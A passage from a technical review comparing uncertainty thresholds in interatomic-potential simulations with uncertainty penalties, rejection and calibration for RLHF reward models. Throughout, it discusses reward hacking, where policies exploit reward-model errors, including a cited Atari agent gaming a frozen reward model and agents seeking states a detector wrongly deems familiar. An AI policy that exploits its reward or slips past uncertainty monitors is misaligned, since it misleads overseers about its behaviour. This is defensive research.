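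The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose 95% of cases are ordinary and the uncertainty covers the error in 97.5% of them. Overall coverage is then 95% even if the uncertainty covers the error in only 47.5% of the remaining cases, which may be the ones the halting rule is meant to catch.

Conformal prediction multiplies every uncertainty by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot correct a bad ranking. In the example, a threshold of 1 on the rescaled uncertainty is the same rule as a threshold of 0.25 on the raw one. Rescaling lets a researcher state the threshold as a tolerable force error instead of finding the raw value by trial and error. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* instead learns a correction that depends on each atom's surroundings, which can change the order. With MACE-MP-0, a widely used general-purpose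 potential, this improved the correlation between uncertainty and error by an order of magnitude.

### Calibrated thresholds in molecular dynamics

Zaverkin and colleagues tested their calibration on MIL-53(Al), a porous crystal whose pores open and close. Their main detectors use the derivatives of the predicted energy with respect to the network's weights. The resulting uncertainties have no physical unit until rescaling converts them to electronvolts per ångström. For comparison, the researchers also calibrated a committee of three potentials.

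With α = 0.5, the force errors often exceeded the calibrated uncertainties, so a simulation could have reached unphysical structures before the software stopped it. With α = 0.05, the uncertainties mostly matched or exceeded the largest errors. The committee overestimated errors more than the other detectors, so it would stop some simulations too early.

This worked even when the researchers used only 45 configurations for training and five for calibration. All 50 were copies of the crystal with randomly displaced atoms, whereas the test configurations came from DFT simulations at 600 kelvin. The formal guarantee did not apply to test data so different from the calibration data, so the good result has been shown only for this material and these detectors.

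For alanine dipeptide, a small molecule used as a model of a protein's backbone, Zaverkin and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.5 electronvolts per ångström from experience rather than by calibration. A lower threshold could have slowed exploration, and a higher one would have let the molecule reach unphysical shapes. For MIL-53(Al), they used 1.0 electronvolts per ångström.

They combined these thresholds with steering towards uncertain arrangements, much as Kulichenko and colleagues did. After the loop collected 512 configurations of alanine dipeptide at 300 kelvin, the energy error was 2.0 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom with steering and 30 without it. Ordinary runs at 1,200 kelvin reached 1.5, but the reference was a classical formula instead of DFT, and real molecules can break apart at such temperatures. Steered and ordinary runs both halted on calibrated uncertainties, so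 the improvement at 300 kelvin is evidence for steering and does not measure the benefit of calibration.

### When new inputs differ from the calibration data

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. A random sample from one fixed collection satisfies this assumption, but a simulation that melts a crystal violates it because the liquid frames come later and differ from the solid frames before them.

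A change in the inputs does no harm if the ratio of error to uncertainty stays in its old range. But in the carbon experiments by Kurniawan and colleagues, the ratio increased with distance from the training data, so a multiplier computed on familiar crystals would have been too small for the unfamiliar structures, where it mattered most.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) measures such a failure in language models. The researchers calibrated models on questions they answered alone, then showed them other agents' answers. When all the other agents gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%, although the questions had not changed. The researchers also tested an existing safeguard that acts on confident answers and escalates the others. When the other agents had flipped a model's answer, the safeguard still accepted their wrong answer in 12% of cases for the pooled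 models and in 71% for the largest single model.

Policy training continually changes the reward model's inputs. If a developer calibrates the reward model on responses from the starting policy, the resulting guarantee applies to that policy and becomes less relevant with each update.

### The price of a low threshold

A lower threshold stops the process sooner but triggers more calls to the costly reference. Podryabinkin and Shapeev measured this trade-off by varying the threshold on the extrapolation grade γ while training a potential for crystalline lithium at 300 kelvin:

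| Threshold on γ | DFT calculations | Typical force error (eV/Å) | Largest force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 1.01 | 3,168 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 1,958 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

The number of calculations falls so steeply because γ is the factor by which a new configuration enlarges the volume of the selected set. At a threshold of 1.01, doubling the volume may take 70 additions, whereas at a threshold of 2, a single addition at least doubles it. Most of the calculations at the lowest thresholds therefore added very little information.

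Podryabinkin and Shapeev recommend a threshold between 2 and 11. The typical error barely changes over this range, but it mostly reflects ordinary vibrations of the crystal, which the potential predicts well at any threshold. The largest error matters more for halting. It was more than twice as high at 11 as at 2, although a maximum depends on a single frame and is noisy, as the value at 1.1 shows. The threshold sweep also covers only a crystal that stays near its starting structure, where a late halt does little damage.

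A better detector can reduce the number of DFT calculations as much as a higher threshold can. With the per-atom grade, a threshold of 1 led to 1,900 calculations instead of 3,712, and the largest error was about the same.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms over a long run. A one-nanosecond simulation with one-femtosecond steps has a million steps. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of familiar arrangements, the run triggers about 1,000 needless DFT calculations. If ten of the million steps are dangerous and the detector catches them all, only about 1% of the alarms are real.

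A thousand extra calculations may be acceptable in a loop that labels and continues, since running DFT throughout would take a million. Consecutive frames are also similar, so one new label can prevent many later alarms. But if false alarms were independent, a program that stopped at the first alarm would complete 10,000 steps only about once in 22,000 attempts. This is another reason to set a lower threshold for saving data than for stopping.

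The false-alarm rate also rises with system size. If each atom had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each frame, 63% of the frames in a 1,000-atom simulation would contain at least one false alarm. A threshold that suits a small simulation can therefore be too low for a large one.

Developers can control the false-alarm rate without labels by applying the conformal argument to the uncertainties alone. They could compute the uncertainty for 9,999 familiar inputs and set the threshold at the 9,990th smallest value. The uncertainty for another familiar input would then have at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. This calculation does not measure how many bad predictions the threshold misses.

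### Thresholds that miss bad predictions

In *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Shuang, Wei and colleagues studied how committees of tungsten potentials can fail to flag large errors. They trained the potentials on a conventional mixture of slightly deformed crystals, simulation snapshots and simple defects, then tested them on more complex defects. They set each committee's threshold from its own uncertainties, so committees of less accurate potentials got higher thresholds. Committees of simple potentials with 15 adjustable functions flagged very few of the unfamiliar structures despite large errors, while committees of potentials with 945 functions flagged many more.

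Even with the larger potentials, a committee of six missed about 16% of the unfamiliar structures when it compared forces and 33% when it compared energies. The extrapolation grade flagged more than 99% of them. The proportion flagged by committees stabilized only with ten or more members, which is more than most researchers use.

The committees then failed almost completely when trained on a different set of 30 slightly deformed crystals and 30 tiny spheres of tungsten surrounded by empty space. All the test structures contained arrangements absent from both groups, but the committee flagged only 0.076% of them. Its uncertainties still correlated strongly with the errors, so the problem was the threshold. Errors and uncertainties were much larger on the spheres than on the crystals, so a single threshold for both had to be high enough for the spheres.

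A halting rule can safely ignore some of the missed structures because their errors were tiny, but the committee also missed structures with errors around 0.1 electronvolts per ångström, a thousand times larger. The extrapolation grade did better, flagging 75% of the structures, but only 10% of the individual atomic surroundings. Shuang and colleagues improved detection by sorting the training data into clusters of similar surroundings and computing a separate grade within each. Their result suggests that detection could get worse in any loop that keeps adding new kinds of data, because the training set becomes more mixed.

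A detector also gives no warning about a region that the simulation never enters. For example, the copper iodide potential missed a spontaneous defect despite its small test error. In *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024) trace such failures to gaps in the training data.

Kang and colleagues trained a potential for copper iodide on a DFT simulation in which no defect formed. In another DFT simulation, a defect formed, but only after 35 picoseconds. Because of its training data, the potential lacked the energy minimum that keeps the defect stable for a while, and 30 simulations of a nanosecond each produced no defects. The potential for silver gallium selenide had the opposite fault, an energy minimum that does not exist in DFT. One simulation ran normally for 480 picoseconds before falling into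 this false minimum, and adding more frames from the original DFT simulation to the training data did not remove it.

Kang and colleagues corrected both potentials by running simulations with a committee of six and labelling unfamiliar frames. They treated the committee's uncertainty as a qualitative signal and used a relative threshold. In each round, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the uncertainty over 300 test frames, then accepted a new frame with probability

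P(u) = ½ [1 + erf((u − μ − 2σ)/(σ√0.2))]

Here erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The probability is 50% at two standard deviations above the mean and over 99.9% at three. A second factor makes very high-energy frames less likely to enter the training set. Copper iodide had the right energy minimum after five rounds.

For silver gallium selenide, whether training corrected the false minimum depended on which uncertainty the researchers used to select frames. When they used disagreement about forces, the simulations happened to reach the false minimum, and the new labels corrected it. When they used disagreement about energy, no simulation reached it during training, so the flaw could remain. The corrected potential had a slightly higher average test error than the uncorrected ones, because training on the distant region reduced its overall accuracy. A developer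 who relied on test error, or on the absence of alarms, would therefore have preferred an uncorrected potential.

Selecting data by uncertainty also complicates calibration. Chepkasov and colleagues explain that the selected configurations are deliberately unusual, so they are not a random sample of those the potential will be used on. Errors measured on them can make the potential look more general than it is. The same bias undermines conformal prediction, because a multiplier computed on selected configurations has no guarantee for ordinary ones.

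Their review, from October 2026, also reports that committee disagreement correlated only weakly and unreliably with the true error in several recent comparisons. Reliable calibration on unlabelled candidates, where the software makes its decisions, remains largely unsolved. Given these problems and the case in which random selection produced a better potential, developers should test an uncertainty-based loop against random labelling with the same budget.

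### Setting a threshold on reward uncertainty

Conformal prediction requires the true error on each calibration case, but developers cannot compute that error from comparisons because comparisons do not include the true reward for any response.

One solution is to use datasets in which people or models have given numerical ratings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to predict a range of quantiles of the rating instead of a single score. They held out 20% of the training data and used conformal prediction to set the width of a 90% interval. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies conformal intervals to the scores of language-model judges and also uses the width to measure uncertainty. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) uses conformal prediction earlier in the process, to give less weight to preference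 pairs with unreliable answers.

Pan and colleagues tested whether interval width could be used to identify reliable predictions. On the half of the UltraFeedback test set with the narrowest intervals, the mean squared error was 0.38, compared with 1.48 on a random half for a reward model without uncertainty estimates. The best competing method reached 0.40. These tests measure ranking on fixed responses, so they don't establish that a threshold would remain valid during policy training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift in the responses could make their intervals less reliable.

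Interval width is also awkward to halt on, because it includes label noise. A threshold on width would keep sending poems back for relabelling when annotators disagree about them, although more labels would hardly narrow the interval. Developers of reward models would do better to halt on an estimate of epistemic uncertainty and use the ratings to check how that estimate relates to error.

If developers have only comparisons, they can check predicted probabilities instead. Among pairs where the reward model gives the first response an 80% chance, people should prefer it about 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) applied a similar test to reward models on RewardBench 2, where the model picks the best of four responses. Accurate models were usually well calibrated. These results, like the low calibration errors in *RewardUQ*, are averages, so they provide little evidence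 of how reliable a reward model is on a single response from a policy that training has changed.

Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, try to keep the calibration valid as the policy changes. Before training on unlabelled prompts, they collect responses with known rewards, and a language-model judge reduces each to a small set of features. At every step, they train a classifier to distinguish the features of these old responses from those of the current policy's responses. With samples of equal size, each calibration case gets the weight

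w = p/(1 − p)

where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the case came from the current policy. A case with p = 0.8 counts four times, and one with p = 0.2 counts a quarter. The conformal quantile therefore depends mostly on old responses that resemble the new ones.

The method also gives the new response a weight, which it attaches to an infinite error. If this weight exceeds a fraction α of the total, the interval expands to the whole reward scale. That would be a natural point to halt, since the calibration data then contain too few similar responses. Lee and colleagues instead use the intervals to adjust the training signal.

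On a toy task in which GPT-2 chose among candidates, their 90% intervals contained the true reward about 93% of the time. That figure is an average over all of training, so coverage could have declined towards the end. The intervals were also wide, covering 36% of the reward scale on average. A more basic limitation is that the method assumes responses with the same features have the same distribution of true rewards throughout training. If the policy finds bad answers with the same features as good ones, the weights cannot correct for it.

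People can check coverage directly by judging a random sample of the current policy's responses at intervals during training. With 200 responses, the standard error of a coverage rate near 90% is about two percentage points, so a fall to 74% would be easy to detect. The sample has to be random because choosing responses for their high uncertainty would introduce the selection bias that Chepkasov and colleagues describe. A random sample can also include responses on which the reward model is wrong but has low uncertainty, which no uncertainty threshold can flag. If these errors are rare, however, 200 responses may contain none, and training can make the policy produce them more often.

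The tungsten result suggests setting separate thresholds for different kinds of prompt. Preference datasets mix mathematics, conversation, safety and creative writing, and a threshold high enough for the most uncertain category could miss serious errors in the others. The lithium thresholds of 2 and 11 do not carry over, because they are specific to γ.

Because of false alarms, developers need a different stopping rule. If each policy update uses eight responses to each of 512 prompts, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives about four flagged responses per update. Stopping at the first flagged response would end training almost immediately. Developers could instead exclude or relabel individual responses and halt training only when the number flagged rises well above four, for example to 20. Similar responses tend to trigger alarms together, so developers would need to measure how much the number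 flagged normally varies under the starting policy before setting the threshold.

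## Penalising or rejecting uncertain rewards during policy training

A molecular simulation can pause for a DFT calculation, but policy training may involve thousands of responses per update, too many for people to check. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to continue training without new labels, either by lowering uncertain rewards or by discarding them.

### Combining the scores of a committee

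Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, rₖ of a committee into a single reward R:

- mean: R = μ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- worst case: R = min rᵢ
- variance penalty: R = μ − λσ², where σ² = (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − μ)²

The constant λ determines how much disagreement lowers the reward. Here is an invented example with four members and λ = 0.5:

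| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.005 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 1.0, 3.5, 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.31 | 0.5 | 1.09 |

B's mean is 0.25 higher than A's, so training on the mean would favour B. A scores clearly higher under the other two rules. With the variance penalty, A scores higher than B once λ exceeds about 0.11.

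The worst case protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. It has no constant to tune, but it ignores every score except the lowest. B would still get 0.5 if the other three members had all given it 4. The variance penalty uses all the scores, but it penalises unusually high scores just as it does unusually low ones. If three members score a response 2 and the fourth scores it 8, the mean is 3.5 and the variance is 6.75. The penalised reward is 0.125, although no member scored the response below 2.

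The penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one reward model may not suit another. Both cautious rules also assume that the members share a zero point, which preference data do not determine.

Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that contains all three rules. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the committee's more pessimistic members but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest reward the adversary can achieve, including this cost, is

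R = −τ log[(1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/τ)]

If τ is very large, the adversary can hardly change the weights, and R is the mean. If τ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and R is the worst case. In between, R is approximately μ − σ²/(2τ), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). This formula is exact when the possible rewards are normally distributed.

For response B, the full formula gives 1.36 at τ = 1 and 0.64 at τ = 0.1, while the variance penalty gives 1.09 and −9.3. The full formula never gives a result below the lowest score, but the variance penalty's result can fall without limit. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small committees, partly because a single low score can dominate the full formula when τ is small.

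Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in policy training, so λ = 1/(2τ) needs no tuning, although they note that the two need not be equal. The resulting penalty can be severe. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their runs, which implies λ = 50, while the best λ they found for best-of-N sampling was 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may partly compensate for badly calibrated variances. Their work is purely theoretical, so nobody has yet shown that λ = 1/(2τ) works well in practice.

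### Results with committees

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each committee had five members, trained on the same data but in different orders and with different starting weights in the last layer.

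For best-of-N sampling, they generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With proxies of 44 million parameters, the committees reached a final gold reward about 30% higher than single reward models did on average, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually declined under the mean, but not under the worst case or the variance penalty.

With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, and the resulting policy was considerably worse.

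These models are now old, and a later comparison was less favourable to the variance penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty with committees of three smaller reward models, to keep their total size similar to that of the single reward model used for comparison. In all four summarisation tests, the policy did worse than one trained on a single reward model without the penalty. It did better in two tests of instruction-following. The members' small size cannot fully explain the poor summarisation results, because larger members did not help in the summarisation test with the worst result.

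### Reward models that output a distribution

A single reward model can also provide an uncertainty estimate if it outputs a distribution of rewards. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. They fit both to ordinary comparisons by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the reward distributions of the two responses.

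Their penalty does not use σ directly. Instead, they calculate how much the response's distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The uncertainty u is the average overlap, and the policy trains on μ − λu. Sun and colleagues compared this method with all three committee rules and two other kinds of reward model. Their policy reached the highest win rate. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model peaked at around step 600, and theirs kept improving for longer. On RewardBench, their reward model's accuracy was 84.2%, close to the 84.8% of a five-member committee that needs five times as much computation.

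However, the overlap is a questionable measure for catching exploits. Two responses with equal means and σ = 1 have an overlap of 1. If the mean of one is 4 higher, the overlap drops to 0.14, and even if its σ is four times as large, the overlap is only 0.54. A response that scores far above the rest therefore tends to count as more certain than an ordinary one, even though its high score may come from an exploit.

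### Dividing by the uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action instead of subtracting a penalty from it:

J = μ/(1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here σₘ is the disagreement within a committee of value estimates, σₕ is the disagreement among simulated annotators, and α and β weight the two. Dividing keeps a positive value positive, however large the uncertainty.

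Singha tested the method in grid worlds and on simulated robots, not on language models. In the largest grid, an agent could collect misleading rewards by visiting trap squares on its way to a goal. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. The mean reward per episode was 166 for the standard agent and 1.2 for the discounting agent. Singha attributes the lower reward to the avoided traps, but reaching the goal was worth 10, so the discounting agent probably often failed to reach it, which could also explain some of the drop in trap visits.

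Division causes a further problem because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. For the two responses in the first example, with the standard deviation as the uncertainty and λ = 0.5, A gets 1.93 and B gets 1.28, so A wins. Subtracting 5 from every score before dividing changes none of the predicted preferences, but A then gets −2.90 and B gets −1.56, so B wins. Dividing a negative number by a larger uncertainty brings it closer to zero, which turns the penalty into a bonus. Developers would have to make sure all rewards are positive before using this method, and the result would still depend on how far above zero they put them.

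### Penalties in best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest place to add a penalty because the policy does not change and the software only has to rank the candidates by penalised reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a version that picks the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound. Under the paper's assumptions, the shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data.

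In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate uncertainty with a second, smaller network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses from the policy. The network's prediction error should be small for responses like these and large for unusual ones. They call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that gives learning agents a bonus for visiting states they cannot yet predict.

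The test used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 candidates per question. The questions had answers that a program could check, so the gold standard was simply whether the answer was correct. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512:

| Candidates ranked by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
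|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates and then fell. The penalty prevented most of this fall. The gain depended on using the reward model's own representation. When the second network learned to reproduce a random network instead, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

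The last row shows that much of the benefit came from avoiding unusual responses, whatever their reward. On the two test sets that differed from the training problems, the software did best when it ignored the reward model and used only the penalty. This result depends as much on the reward model as on the penalty, because a reward model that still ranked answers well on these problems would have improved on the penalty alone.

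### Rejection and the HALT state

A high enough reward can outweigh an uncertainty penalty, but it cannot prevent rejection. If the limit on the standard deviation is 1, response B, at 1.52, is rejected even if its mean score is 100. In best-of-N sampling, the software then chooses among the remaining candidates, or falls back on an ordinary response if none remain.

During policy training, developers also have to decide how a rejected response affects the policy. They can leave it out of the update, so that it doesn't make the policy more or less likely to produce such responses. Or they can give it the lowest possible reward, which teaches the policy to avoid them.

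*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) takes the second approach, using simulated robots. It is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. The method first trains a model to predict the robot's next state from its current state and action. The agent then practises inside this model, where it may find actions that work only because the model is wrong.

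To prevent this, Kidambi and colleagues train four such models and measure their largest disagreement about the next state:

disc(s, a) = maxᵢⱼ |fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)|

Here s is the state, a the action and fᵢ the prediction of model i. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the agent moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, the discounted total is −κ/(1 − γ). For κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is −100.

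Without the penalty, the agent can have an incentive to stop early. If the agent loses one point per step, halting after 10 steps with no further reward gives a higher score than completing a 100-step task. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that ends the episode with a reward of zero, which discourages halting only if the agent could expect positive rewards by continuing.

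Kidambi and colleagues prove a limit on how far an agent's value in the real environment can fall below its value in the model with the HALT state. Apart from a term for the starting states, the limit is 2γR_max·α/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward and α bounds the model's error in the region treated as known. At γ = 0.99 this is almost 20,000·R_max·α. Since values range from −100·R_max to 100·R_max, the limit is of little use unless α is well below 1%. A threshold on disagreement does not guarantee any particular α, so the evidence for the practical method comes from experiments.

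Those experiments covered 20 combinations of simulated robot and dataset. MOReL had the best average result in 12 of them, and the next best method in 5. The agent improved nearly steadily with the HALT state. Without it, the agent often did as well as earlier methods at first, but on three of the four robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred steps of training.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL, which halts, with MOPO, a method from the same period that subtracts a graded penalty. On the 12 tasks of another benchmark, MOReL's average score was 64 and MOPO's was 37. MOReL did better on all eight tasks with two of the robots and worse on all four with the third. This is only weak evidence for halting over a graded penalty, because Kidambi and colleagues took MOPO's scores from the MOPO paper and the methods differ in other ways. *Adaptive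 Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a stronger graded penalty brought the agent's reward in the learned model closer to its reward in the simulator, but also lowered the reward in the learned model.

Disagreement within a committee can trigger both HALT in MOReL and the stop in a molecular simulation, but the two have different effects. Stopping a simulation doesn't change how the atoms move, so a run restarted with the same potential and starting conditions would go to the same place again. Changing that outcome requires retraining the potential with a new label. In MOReL, HALT carries a penalty, so the agent can learn to stay in states that its existing data covers well, without any new data.

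That is an advantage when labels are unavailable, but it keeps the agent out of the unfamiliar region. A potential becomes usable in a new region once DFT has supplied data from it, whereas an agent trained with HALT may never discover that a region beyond the threshold was safe and valuable. Training also rewards the agent for finding states that the detector wrongly treats as familiar, because it can collect exaggerated rewards there without halting. Atoms in a simulation are drawn to arrangements whose energy the potential underestimates, but the simulation does not reward them for escaping detection.

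*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The method treats each token, a word or part of a word, as one step. Its reward model also predicts which tokens could come next in the responses it was trained on. If the policy chooses a token that this prediction rules out, the method gives it the lowest possible value. Other tokens get their ordinary value, as long as the policy goes on to choose tokens that the prediction allows.

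Dai and colleagues tested the signal on responses from policy training. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on just 58.1%, not far above chance, when they contained unsupported ones. The proportion of responses with unsupported tokens grew during training. In theory, a token is unsupported if its predicted probability is zero, but language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so in practice researchers have to choose a cut-off.

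### Group-based training

Many developers now train policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The result, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

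One wrong reward therefore affects the whole group. Pan and colleagues give an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer gets a reward of 8. A long one full of bold type and buzzwords gets 20, which raises the average to 9. The long answer then has an advantage of +1.66 and the concise one has −0.15, so the update discourages the better response.

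Pan and colleagues convert the width of each reward's conformal interval into a noise variance nᵢ. They subtract the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards, which leaves an estimate s² of the real differences in quality. The new advantage is

Aᵢ = [s²/(s² + nᵢ)] · (rᵢ − μ)/s

The factor in square brackets is close to 1 for a reliable reward and close to 0 for a very uncertain one. Suppose the long answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The long answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the concise answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because μ is still the ordinary average, which includes the inflated reward. Leaving the long answer out of the average, or giving it less weight, would fix this. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

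Ono and colleagues look at the sign of the advantage, since a wrong sign makes training reinforce a bad response or suppress a good one. They calculate how much the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign:

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

Here Aⱼ is the response's reward minus the group average, hⱼ is the reward model's embedding of the response, and h̄ is the group's average embedding. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. If ε = 0.1, a response with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 2 from the average embedding has Δⱼ = 0.25 and a factor of 0.6. At a distance of 10, Δⱼ is 0.05 and the factor is −1, so training discourages the response instead of encouraging it.

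For a positive advantage, multiplying by this factor is the same as subtracting ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖. The method is therefore another uncertainty penalty, with uncertainty measured as distance from the rest of the group. It doesn't need a committee or access to the reward model's training data, and it adds almost no computing time. However, like an uncertainty estimated on pairs of responses, this distance can miss an exploit that all the responses to a prompt share.

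Ono and colleagues compared five ways of training a policy. The table shows the percentage of the time that the gold standard preferred the policy's response to a reference response. S stands for summarisation and I for following instructions, and the column headings give the language model and its size in billions of parameters.

| Method | S, Pythia 1 | S, Qwen 1.5 | S, Pythia 2.8 | S, Qwen 3 | I, Qwen 1.5 | I, Qwen 3 |
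|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Token rejection (Dai and colleagues) | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| Embedding-based penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Sign-based weights | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

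The sign-based method did best in five of the six tests, though its lead was small with the 3-billion-parameter models. Token rejection was the best method in one test and the worst in another. Ordinary training made the policy worse on the instruction-following tasks, and most of the safeguards only reduced the decline.

These results probably overstate how well every method performs, because Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the gold standard. A developer who has only a proxy cannot do this. Several of the results for competing methods come from a single run.

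### Uncertainty penalties and KL penalties

A KL penalty also restrains the policy, but it does not depend on the reward model. Suppose a policy raises the share of one kind of response from 1% to 10% and reduces all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is about 0.14, whether those responses are correct answers that the reward model has often seen or a new exploit. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.014 in both cases. An uncertainty penalty would ideally be close to zero for the correct answers and large for the exploit.

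Dai and colleagues object to KL penalties mainly because the region where the reward model is reliable can extend far from the starting policy in some directions and end close to it in others. A penalty strong enough to prevent exploits nearby also prevents improvements further away. The twentyfold difference in KL coefficients that Coste and colleagues found fits this account, since a policy trained with a cautious committee of reward models needed a much smaller penalty.

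The sign-based weights still needed a strong enough KL penalty. Ono and colleagues repeated one summarisation test with different KL coefficients. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed even with the weights. At 0.005 and 0.01, the weights gave a better result than the KL penalty alone. They also compared the method with stopping ordinary training at the ideal moment, when the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100. The sign-based method ended with a higher gold reward.

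The two penalties can also be combined in a single term. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL term for each response by the variance of its reward:

R(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

The policy can then freely change the probability of a response whose reward is well known, but has to stay closer to the starting policy where the reward is uncertain. In a simulated choice among three options, a policy that ignored the variance had a 39% chance of doing worse than random choice, compared with 0.15% for one that took it into account. The example assumes that the errors are independent and that their variances are known exactly, which makes the problem much easier than it is with a real reward model.

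Banerjee and colleagues also trained 80 language-model policies with each method for several combinations of policy and reward model. The rewards of the variance-aware policies varied less between runs. This makes a bad outcome less likely, but rewards also vary little when a policy stays close to its starting point, so low variation alone is not evidence of a better policy.

Neither kind of penalty helps much if the reward model gives wrong scores with low uncertainty to responses close to the starting policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that uses written rules instead of uncertainty. During training, a separate language model reads the policy's responses and writes a rule against each new way of exploiting the reward that it finds. A judge checks later responses against these rules, and a response that breaks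 one loses reward.

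## Sending uncertain cases to a better judge and retraining

The reward model needs new labels to get better at judging unfamiliar responses, and penalties and rejection don't provide them. The closest equivalent of pausing for a DFT calculation is to send an uncertain response to a person or a stronger model for labeling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) already proposed detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a human operator. It also reported that an agent playing an Atari game learned to exploit a frozen reward model, which received no new labels during training. The true game score collapsed while the reward model's score stayed high.

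### Routing uncertain pairs to a reasoning model

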